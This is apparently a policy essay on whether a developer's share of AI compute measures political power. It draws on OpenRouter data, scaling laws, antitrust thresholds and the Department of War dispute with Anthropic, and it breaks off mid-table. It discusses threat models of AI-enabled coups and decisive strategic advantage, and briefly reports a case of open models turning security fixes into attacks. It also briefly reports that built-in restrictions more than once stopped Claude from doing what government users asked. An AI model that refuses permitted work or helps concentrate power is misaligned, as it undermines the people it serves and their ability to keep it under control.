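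Later figures are lower, but they may not be comparable. In one week of September, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion of OpenRouter's 127 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore handled 48% of all tokens, but 74% of those assigned to either country. More than a third were assigned to neither, perhaps because the count by country included only the most popular models. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens (53%), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

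OpenRouter's figures leave out direct sales and measure tokens rather than spending. Tunguz (2026), an investor who blogs about AI, calculates that DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest open model, costs roughly 90% less than GPT-5.2. If Chinese models handled two thirds of the tokens at a tenth of their competitors' price, they would account for only about a sixth of the spending.

These figures are good evidence that many customers have an alternative to the closed American developers, which limits how much those developers can charge for ordinary work. They provide little evidence about who has the strongest model or whose chips the open models run on. Akimitsu cites research by Widder and colleagues, who argue that talk of "open" AI obscures how concentrated the underlying computing infrastructure is.

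### The same model with 100 times the compute

Suppose two companies, Dogwood and Elm, download the same open-weight model. Dogwood has a million H100e and Elm has 10,000. Assume for simplicity that one H100e runs one copy of the model.

| | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies working at once | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Time for one job that takes a copy an hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time for a million such jobs | 1 hour | 100 hours |
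| Time for a million such jobs, plus ten hours of work that nobody can divide up | 11 hours | 110 hours |
| Month-long experiments that half the compute can support, at 5,000 H100e each | 100 | 1 |

Elm gets an equally good answer to a single question, just as fast. It can also study the weights for hidden flaws or loyalties, and no developer can cut it off. These are important protections. A newspaper checking a few thousand leaked documents doesn't need a million copies of the model.

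Dogwood's advantage is in work that it can split into many parts, such as searching all of a country's important software for flaws. Its lead shrinks from 100-fold to tenfold when ten hours of the work have to happen in sequence. But it can also make many attempts at one hard problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed.

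The experiments matter most in the long run. Dogwood can test 100 ideas for a better model in the time Elm takes to test one, and can then do a far larger training run. If Dogwood keeps the resulting model to itself, the two companies are equal for only one generation.

Some open models are also too large for small organisations to run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, storing them would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and running the model would take more. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, 35 would cost about $610,000 a year. A local newspaper would probably pay a cloud company to run the model instead, and that company could refuse. The newspaper could then look for another company with the same model, which isn't possible when only the developer and its chosen partners have the weights.

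However, some dangerous uses need very little compute. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in September and October. Open models make it harder for one group to monopolise hacking tools, but they also supply those tools to criminals.

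### Can developers stop sharing?

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but it can attach conditions to its next model or not publish it. In August 2026, Z.ai released its flagship model, GLM-5.3, with a new condition, according to Tunguz. A company that hosts models for customers and has had more than $10 billion of revenue in any 12-month period must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Two days earlier, Z.ai had released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

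This condition would affect Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not a university or a small cloud company, so it does little to concentrate access and could even help smaller cloud companies compete. But it shows that Z.ai is willing to decide who may sell its best model. The House Homeland Security Committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The committee was arguing against dependence on China, however, and Beijing may not impose a restriction it has only considered.

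Developers have changed their minds about open models in both directions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open AI in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. The Chinese company Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Giving away an expensive model is hard to sustain without another source of income, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of Chinese developers' business strategies as uncertain.

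Nvidia may help keep open models available. Tunguz reports that it has committed $26 billion over five years to developing them because they make it less dependent on a few large customers. If this works, the dominant chip supplier will be paying to spread AI models more widely, and the people who run those models will buy more of its chips.

### What would count as real dispersal?

A fall in the price of an older ability isn't evidence that concentration is easing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. This gives people cheaper AI, but whoever has the newest model is still up to a year ahead. A rising Chinese share of OpenRouter traffic is also weak evidence, because customers may be choosing the cheapest model that is good enough.

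Frontier AI capability would be dispersed if an open-weight model came within a few weeks of the leading developers' internal models on private tests of hacking and AI research, and if several independent organisations had enough chips to run it on a large scale. Open models are still about half a year behind on hacking, even compared with the closed models that outsiders can test.

If the leading developers stopped letting outsiders use their new models, that would also show how much followers depend on copying. If followers kept up without any outputs to copy, the ability to build frontier AI would have spread. If they fell further behind, much of their earlier progress must have depended on the leaders' willingness to sell access.

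## Does a share of compute measure political power?

Once a developer publishes a model, everyone can have the same AI, but the chips stay where they were. Treating those chips as a political warning sign relies on an argument with four premises:

- More compute gives its holder better AI, or more copies of it.
- Better or more numerous AI gives an advantage in tasks that matter politically.
- The holder can direct the AI to those tasks.
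- Other people can't resist the result or withdraw from it.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

### From chips to better AI

The link between compute and capability is one of the best-established findings in AI. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), measured how well models of many sizes predicted the next piece of text. The models' error, or "loss", fell smoothly as training compute grew, and roughly followed this formula:

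loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Small falls in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do. Epoch AI still regards growth in compute as the main physical trend behind progress at the frontier.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why governments might use compute to steer AI. Large data centres are detectable. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can withhold them, which is much harder to do with ideas or published software. Compute is also quantifiable, because people can count chips and know how fast each one is.

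Later evidence supports some of this. Outsiders can find large data centers and estimate how many chips a company has, though sometimes with large errors. Smuggling and foreign rentals have made denying access to compute harder than it first seemed. These properties make compute convenient to regulate, but they don't settle whether it measures power over people.

A developer's share of the world's compute can shrink while its capability grows, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the training compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present level in about 27 months without buying more chips. The leader can use the same methods, so the gap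 between them may not close. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, so a developer that began the year with 9% and bought nothing would have ended it with about 3%, but could have trained a better model than before.

Developers also rank differently in compute than in model capability. Anthropic was using about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet by November 2026 their best public models scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a slightly unfair test of whether compute predicts capability, because Anthropic rented a lot more compute during 2026 and outsiders don't know which company had the most by November.

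Compute is a fairly good guide to which companies can compete at the frontier, but a poor one to which of them is ahead. Even with perfect data, a difference as small as OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic, a factor of about 1.5, would predict little. If, as in the earlier illustration, a twelvefold increase in compute and efficiency together adds 14 points to the index, that advantage would add two points, less than the gap between some successive models. A tenfold advantage would add 13 points, or about eleven months of progress.

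Successful models also help a developer get more compute, because their revenue and the investment it attracts pay for chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for AI coding grew. A rising compute share can therefore be a sign of a lead that customers noticed months earlier.

### How much compute does a political task need?

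Some politically dangerous tasks need a fixed amount of compute, regardless of how much anyone else has. Suppose a government wants an AI model to read 10,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 340 million people, or 3.4 trillion tokens a day. A model with 40 billion parameters performs about 80 billion operations per token. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed could therefore read about 10,000 tokens a second, or roughly 860 million a day. The government would need about 4,000 H100s.

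That is 0.025% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, far too little to stand out in a table of market shares. Getting the messages would be harder, because it takes legal authority, cooperation from phone and internet companies, or a successful hack.

Other tasks are contests, in which an advantage depends on what the other side has. An attacker looking for flaws in a bank's software is racing the people trying to fix them, and a developer that automates its research is racing other developers. Relative compute matters much more in these contests, but a share of the world total can still mislead, because the bank's defenders can't use all the chips that the attacker doesn't own.

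### Chips that choose posts and advertisements

Meta's share of the world's chips overstates its frontier AI effort, because many of those chips recommend posts and advertisements. They could still be used for political harm. The systems that select posts for Instagram are large transformers, the same broad type of AI as the models behind chatbots. Stead and Hobbs include the algorithmic selection of information among the ways a small group could shape what people know and believe. Meta could attempt this on the same chips by changing what the system promotes, but its employees would have to help or fail to notice.

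There is less evidence that changing a feed changes political opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some American Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw noticeably different posts, but the researchers found no significant change in political attitudes or polarisation. A chronological feed isn't designed to persuade anyone, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect from a feed tuned to favour a candidate. Still, the result suggests that changing what people think by changing what they see is harder than the amount of compute involved might imply.

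### Why political scientists separate resources from power

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On this relational view, power always concerns particular people and particular behaviour. An employer may be able to make an employee work late but not change how the employee votes.

David Baldwin, who studies power in international relations, warns against treating resources such as money as if they were power, and against reducing power to a single number. Using a share of compute to measure political power does both. The share does not show whom the holder is trying to influence or what the holder wants them to do, and these matter because a resource can be decisive for one purpose and useless for another.

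One advantage of resource measures for a warning system is that analysts can observe resources before anyone uses them. An observer often can't tell whether A could make B do something until A tries, and by then a warning may be too late. Baldwin's objection is therefore a reason to collect more information alongside chip counts rather than abandoning them.

The AI Power Disparity Index, a measure that researchers proposed in 2025, would collect some of that information. It builds on Dahl's work and describes the power of one actor, A, over another, B, in six parts:

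- Bases: the resources A could use, such as compute, money, data or legal authority.
- Means: how A uses them, for example by passing a law or refusing a sale.
- Scope: which parts of B's behaviour A can affect.
- Degree: how much A changes the probability that B will act in a certain way.
- Cost to A of exerting the influence.
- Cost to B of complying, or of refusing.

Compute is only one base of power, and no base has an effect until somebody uses it. The proposal also includes the domain of power, which is the number and importance of the others an actor can influence.

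The index is still a framework without scores. Its designers recommend that experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which they answer several rounds of anonymous questions and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. The experts would also have to decide whether the parts can be added up at all, since there is no obvious way to weigh owning a million chips against being able to pass a law. The initial version treats the technology sector as one group, although it could be split into individual companies. This is a limitation because the outcome of a dispute between a government and one developer may depend on whether another developer is willing to take its place.

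### When the Department of War tried to direct Anthropic

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, buys frontier models from private developers and isn't named in the main data on who owns AI chips. Anthropic, one of its suppliers, was using the equivalent of around 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Measured by compute, Anthropic would have looked much more powerful than the department in the dispute that followed.

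This account comes mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

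On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that excludes a company from certain military procurement. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

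Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Agencies including the Treasury and NASA began cutting off access within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

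Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts because Hegseth had labelled it a risk under two laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, took the opposite view of the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined to suspend the designation in April, partly because it did not want judges to manage the supply of military AI during a conflict. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The majority accepted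 that the department had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's opinions.

The legal outcome is not final. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

### What Anthropic's compute could not do

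Anthropic's compute gave it no control over the copies of Claude that the military already had. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic delivered a model to the department or a contractor, it could not see users' requests, change the model or shut it down. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. No amount of compute would have let it stop a military operation that used an existing copy.

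Anthropic had influence before delivery because it decided how to train each model. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case in 2025 involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. The majority's fear that a model might refuse to work during an operation is therefore compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no remote switch.

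The index's categories help separate these kinds of influence. The index has no scores for any case, so the entries below are rough judgements based on the court records.

| | Department's power over Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the department |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Contracts, legal authority, influence over contractors | A model the department valued, and the staff and compute to build the next one |
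| Means | Cancelling contracts, blacklisting, threatening compulsion | Refusing terms, training limits into models, suing |
| Scope | Anthropic's access to government and defence customers | Which new models the department gets, and on what terms |
| Degree | High for government sales, apparently none for the two bans | Low while other suppliers accept the department's terms |
| Cost of using the power | Losing Claude, switching suppliers, lawsuits | Possibly billions of dollars in revenue |
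| Cost to the other side of refusing | Possibly billions of dollars in revenue | Replacing Claude throughout its systems |

One overall score would be misleading, as the entry for degree shows. The department did serious damage to Anthropic's government business, but nothing in the court records suggests that Anthropic gave up either ban. But in June, a single letter about export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone within hours. Anthropic's resistance depended on what officials demanded and which legal power they used, not on its share of compute.

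Competition between developers weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at about the time Anthropic lost the department's business. With only one capable developer, the department would have had to accept the bans, do without frontier AI or force the developer to cooperate. Greater concentration would have made Anthropic's refusal more powerful, but it would also have given the government a stronger reason to compel the company to cooperate.

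Anthropic's lead in capability seems to have helped it more than its chips did. In April, less than two months after the president's order, it announced Mythos Preview. The White House soon held talks with Anthropic about collaborating, and the court order cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. Officials were willing to work with a company that their colleagues had called a security threat, though the model's abilities may not be the only reason, since Lin's temporary ruling had removed a legal obstacle by then.

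Anthropic also had many allies. Court records list supporting briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Such resistance is hard to predict from anyone's compute. It also relied on independent courts and on people who could criticise the government or their employer's customers without losing everything.

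Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for AI-driven concentration of power, but it involves two opposite dangers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which would be a worrying power for an unelected company. Anthropic feared that a government would use AI for mass surveillance. An analyst could not determine which danger was greater even from every company's exact share of compute.

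### When compute share is informative

The compute a group owns indicates reasonably well how many AI workers it can run at most, but the limit is much higher for a group that can take over other people's chips. For example, the US government's own chips are a poor guide to what it could run in an emergency, because it has legal authority over the companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

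A developer's share of compute can rise whether or not others lose compute, so trends in share are more useful alongside the total supply. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and one developer's share doubles from 10% to 20% in a year. If the total triples over the same year, everyone else goes from 90 units to 240. If the total doesn't grow, everyone else falls from 90 to 80.

The first case is closer to recent experience. Epoch AI expects global compute to roughly triple again in 2026, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will grow even faster. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP, so supply may not keep growing this quickly. If supply growth slows while the two companies continue to gain share, a rise of a few percentage points in their share would be a more serious warning sign than the same rise today.

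Building frontier AI also requires a lot of compute, so a very small share is good evidence that an organisation can't train a leading model itself. It could still rent access to one, download a slightly older one or order somebody else to supply one. A small share may also be enough for tasks that need a fixed amount of compute, such as reading citizens' messages.

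## What level of concentration would be dangerous?

Competition authorities use numerical thresholds to decide when a market is too concentrated. American agencies become suspicious above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and the European Commission generally considers a company dominant once it has held half of a market for some time. Nobody designed either number to detect a threat to democracy. People who worry about concentrated power use other standards, such as a majority of the world's compute or sole access to a dangerous capability. By some of these standards, concentration is already high enough to warrant alarm.

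### The American and European thresholds

According to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, and a rise of more than 100 points is significant. American agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by that much and leaves the market highly concentrated. O'Melveny's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Final Merger Guidelines* adds that the same rise is enough if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market.

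According to Paul Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the agencies set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, then raised it to 2,500 and the increase they treat as suspicious to 200 points, and returned to the older figures in 2023. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 version, according to The Global Legal Post. A market with an HHI of 2,100 therefore counted as highly concentrated in 2009, moderately concentrated in 2015 and highly concentrated again in 2024, even if no company's share had changed. The threshold partly reflects how many harmless mergers the authorities are willing to challenge, and it doesn't bind judges (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

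European law focuses more on a single company's position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe a dominant company as one strong enough to act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally evidence of dominance by itself, while dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) calls the range below 40% a "soft safe harbor" and reports that the guidelines took effect on 10 October 2026.

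Two of the Commission's qualifications matter for AI. A company with less than 40% of the market can still be dominant if its customers depend on it or its competitors have serious capacity limits, as many cloud companies do because chips are scarce. But a high share means less in a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles, because it may not last. The Commission gives more weight to a high share that is stable.

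The European Commission also adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, for deals that companies notify after 1 January, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presents them as a relaxation that Germany and France had pushed for. The April draft called a market share of 25% to 40% "material" and one of 50% or more "very high", according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026). Google's quarter of the world's AI compute would be just inside the "material" band.

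### What these thresholds can miss

In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court drew on the work of economists who associated concentrated markets with stagnation and higher prices. The reasons for enforcing merger law have shifted since then, but "The Monopoly Problem" (2026), in *Merger Law*, concludes that the law today protects against higher prices. European judges have sometimes looked beyond prices. In the Google Android case, the EU's General Court said that having more than one source of information online also helps ensure plurality in a democratic society.

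Economic concentration may lead to political power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can then use to protect its market. But this takes time, and the argument applies to a cement company as much as to an AI developer. It also doesn't explain why the danger would begin at 1,800.

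A market can have a low HHI while one company has a decisive advantage. Ten developers with 10% of sales each have an HHI of only 1,000, but the situation would still be dangerous if one of them had an AI system that could break into almost any government network and kept it for its own staff. A high HHI doesn't always mean political danger, either. If two companies each sell half of the world's translation software, the HHI is 5,000, but the likely harm is that translation costs too much.

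The result also depends heavily on how analysts define the market. When companies with shares of a% and b% merge, the index rises by:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merged. At the end of 2025, they had 28.4% and 19.4% of the compute held by the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's data, so the merger would raise the HHI by about 1,100, from 2,220 to 3,320. The agencies would presume it illegal. But the two companies had only 10.9% and 7.4% of all the AI compute in operation. On that basis, the merger would pass comfortably, because the HHI would rise by only about 160 and stay below 1,200, and the merged company's 18.3% share would be well under the 30% limit.

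Merger thresholds also apply only to mergers, so a developer that went from 10% to 60% by renting more chips every month would never trigger them. European law would then probably consider it dominant, but the European Commission says a company may legally become dominant on its merits. The law forbids abusing that position, such as by unfairly shutting out competitors.

### Does AI governance have its own limit?

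There is no agreed limit on how much of the world's AI compute one company or country may hold. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration by its effect, which is the lasting disempowerment of most people, and they don't set a threshold for any resource.

One American rule did limit shares of compute, but it was meant to limit dispersal abroad rather than concentration. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export regulation that offered large cloud companies easier approval for data centres abroad. To qualify, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. The rule shows that a government may see concentration differently when the compute is on its own territory.

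### More than half of the world's compute

A majority is the most obvious threshold. If every chip ran equally good AI, someone with more than half the compute could run more AI workers than everyone else combined. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, observers become alarmed about a merger that would put 60% of America's AI compute under one owner.

No rule in politics gives special power to whoever holds a majority of the world's compute. Someone with 51% could do only slightly more than with 49%, and the other 49% might be enough to defend a country's banks and ministries. A majority matters more on the Bitcoin network, where whoever has most of the computing power can reverse their own recent payments, because the software accepts the record with the most computation behind it.

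A better model also changes the share that matters. Suppose the leader's AI does q times as much useful work per chip as everyone else's. The leader can match the rest of the world when its share of compute is:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

A developer whose AI is as good as its rivals' needs half of all operating compute to match their combined output. It needs a third if its AI is twice as productive per chip, and a tenth if it is nine times as productive. OpenAI had about 11% of operating compute at the end of 2025, so it would have needed AI that was roughly eight times as productive per chip. No public evidence suggests that its AI was that productive. This calculation assumes that work adds up, which is wrong for problems that only the best model can solve. But because the share needed depends so much on productivity, a threshold based on share alone is hard to defend.

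No company is close to having half of AI compute. The United States passed that level long ago, since 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone there. Whether that should count depends on whether the compute is "under one decision-maker". Normally, dozens of competing companies decide what American chips run, but an emergency law could quickly change who decides, even if the chips stayed where they are.

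### How many owners make a majority?

A related measure is the smallest number of holders who could control more than half of the total by acting together. Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed it for cryptocurrencies in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017) and called it the Nakamoto coefficient, after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor.

The three largest owners of AI compute together held a majority of it, 55%, at the end of 2025. Google had about 25%, Microsoft 17.5% and Amazon 12.5%. Google and Microsoft alone had 42.5%. The count of three is fairly robust, but a majority would take four owners if the four hyperscalers other than Google had equal shares of their combined 46%.

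| Who is counted | Largest shares | Fewest with more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, by location of chips | United States 72% | 1 |
| Chip designers, by value of sales in early 2026 | Nvidia 83% | 1 |
| Five frontier developers, by compute used | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | 2 |
| All owners of AI compute | Google 25%, Microsoft 17.5%, Amazon 12.5% | 3 |
| All users of AI compute | OpenAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10% | At least 5 |

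The Nvidia figure comes from Stead and Hobbs. The last row assumes that no unidentified user had more compute than OpenAI.

This count is easier to explain than the HHI, and it raises the concrete question of whether these three companies could cooperate against everyone else. But it doesn't show how evenly the shares are divided. Shares of 49% and 2% give a count of two, and so do shares of 26% and 25%, although the company with 49% hardly needs its partner. The count also doesn't account for the many chips that the three owners have rented out.

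European competition law has a useful test of whether a small group could act together. When companies have no formal links, the European Commission considers whether they could reach a common understanding, notice if one of them broke it and punish that company, and whether competitors and customers would be too weak to disrupt it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably notice if one of them sharply cut its prices. A plot to seize power would be much harder to coordinate, because its members would have to trust one another while committing crimes. The test fits better if a government directs all three companies.

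### A lead that rivals couldn't close together

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as a technological and strategic lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Stead and Hobbs use the same phrase for AI-enabled military and intelligence abilities that could neutralise an adversary's defences and means of deterrence. Followers usually catch up with a leader, so a decisive lead must be one they couldn't close even by pooling their resources.

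Britain used a simple version of this comparison from 1889, when its policy was to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Google wouldn't meet that standard in compute, since it owned 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 while Microsoft and Amazon together owned 6 million. OpenAI wouldn't meet it among frontier developers either. Measured by the location of chips, the United States would meet it even against all other countries combined.

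A capability lead needs a different calculation. In the earlier illustration, a twelvefold increase in compute and efficiency together adds 14 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of the previous record in November. At the end of 2025, the other four frontier developers together had about 4.1 times as much compute as Anthropic. On the same assumptions, that is worth:

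14 × ln(4.1) ÷ ln(12) ≈ 8 points

So a coalition of the four could have closed a five-point gap with compute alone, provided their methods were as good as Anthropic's. This calculation overstates the coalition's strength, because its members use different kinds of chips in different buildings and would have to share secrets with competitors.

The bigger problem with this standard is that it may be too strict. A group that needs only a month to disable its opponents doesn't need a permanent lead. Conversely, a lead that rivals could never close might be harmless if the leader's AI were better only at chemistry. An analyst would have to judge whether the leader could do something irreversible before rivals catch up, but nobody has good estimates of how long the leader would need.

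### Being the only one with a dangerous ability

The AI coup report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar supports a more specific standard: exclusive access to abilities that someone could use to force others to obey. Hacking is the clearest current example, and mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are others. This standard has the best causal argument because it concerns what the holder can do to people rather than how many chips it has.

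To measure concentration, an analyst would choose one ability and count the organisations that have it and answer to different people. Counting is hard because some organisations depend on others for access. In April 2026 about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defence, but all of them got it from Anthropic, which could cut them off. Their access made it harder for Anthropic to hide what the model could do, but it didn't make them independent holders of the ability. An organisation that had downloaded an equally good open-weight model would have counted as an independent holder.

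Sole access doesn't guarantee control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. It had few bombs at first, and using them would have been an enormous and obvious act of war. An AI hacking tool might be more useful for gaining power because its owner could use it secretly and run thousands of copies. But it might stop working as soon as the victims fixed their software.

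### Measuring the balance between states

Political scientists have long tried to measure concentrated power between countries. Albert Hirschman, for whom the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is partly named, introduced a measure built on squared shares in 1945 out of an interest in politics. In Akimitsu's account, Hirschman's founding idea was that a large state could draw smaller countries' trade towards itself and then exploit their dependence.

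Hirschman applied the measure to the trade of the country that might become dependent. By this method, a ministry that rents all of its compute from one foreign company scores 10,000, even if that company has 3% of the world market. The measure can also be applied to a developer's suppliers. If Anthropic's announced commitments to Google, SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft are a rough guide to where its compute will come from, its suppliers have an HHI of about 2,750, equivalent to between three and four equal suppliers. The HHI is only approximate because the commitments cover different periods and the SpaceX figure is a maximum.

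J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey went further in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They estimated each major power's share of six resources: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. They averaged these and calculated how concentrated the averages were:

CON = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

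Here sᵢ is each state's share as a fraction and N is the number of states. The result is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. Unlike the HHI, it doesn't automatically rise when there are few holders. The five frontier developers, whose HHI of 2,220 looked alarming, score only 0.17. If the United States and China were the only two countries, with compute split 72 to 10, they would score 0.76.

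Singer and colleagues tested whether equal powers deter each other or whether peace is more likely when one power is clearly strongest. In the nineteenth century, greater concentration of power went with more war among the major powers, while in the twentieth it went with less. Less than 150 years of data on a few states can't prove much, but the finding is a strong reason to doubt any fixed threshold. The same level of concentration may be dangerous under one set of alliances and weapons and stabilising under another. The study also concerned war between states, and a dominant state can keep the peace abroad while oppressing its own people.

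### How quickly could two developers reach 80%?

A threshold is more useful if it gives people time to act after someone crosses it. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is therefore:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The table sets the world's initial compute at 100 units.

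| Years | Two developers | Everyone else | Two developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

The two companies' share of compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes half after a little over three. For most of that time, everyone else's compute is also growing quickly, but in the fifth year it grows by only 28%. The trend cannot last through the sixth year, because the two companies would then need more compute than exists.

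Money could slow it sooner, because spending on AI chips and data centres already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction, according to Epoch AI. Once the two developers used nearly all the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their own use only if world spending more than doubled each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of America's present GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

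OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025, down from threefold. If chips kept improving at the same yearly rate, its compute would grow about 3.35-fold a year. If the world's total compute still tripled each year, OpenAI's share would take more than six years to double. But if the world's growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the share would again double in about two and a half years. The projection depends on the difference between two growth rates that are both hard to predict.

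Other companies would resist too. Google and Meta together own a third of the world's compute and have their own frontier labs, so they have a reason not to rent every chip to their competitors. The 84% would also be split between two rivals, and if their shares were equal, neither would have a majority.

Even so, the illustration shows why an alarm at 50% would come late. At that rate, the two companies go from 40% to 50% in about nine months, less time than many competition cases take. An alarm at 30% would give about 21 months before they reach 50%.

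### One threshold or several?

A combined test could look for a large share of compute, a large capability lead, closed access, and weak outside checks such as courts and competitors. Google at the end of 2025 and Anthropic in April 2026 make a good comparison because a test based on compute and one based on access would give different results for them.

| | Google, end of 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
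|---|---|---|
| Compute | Owned 25% of the world total | Used 7% at the end of 2025 and owned almost none |
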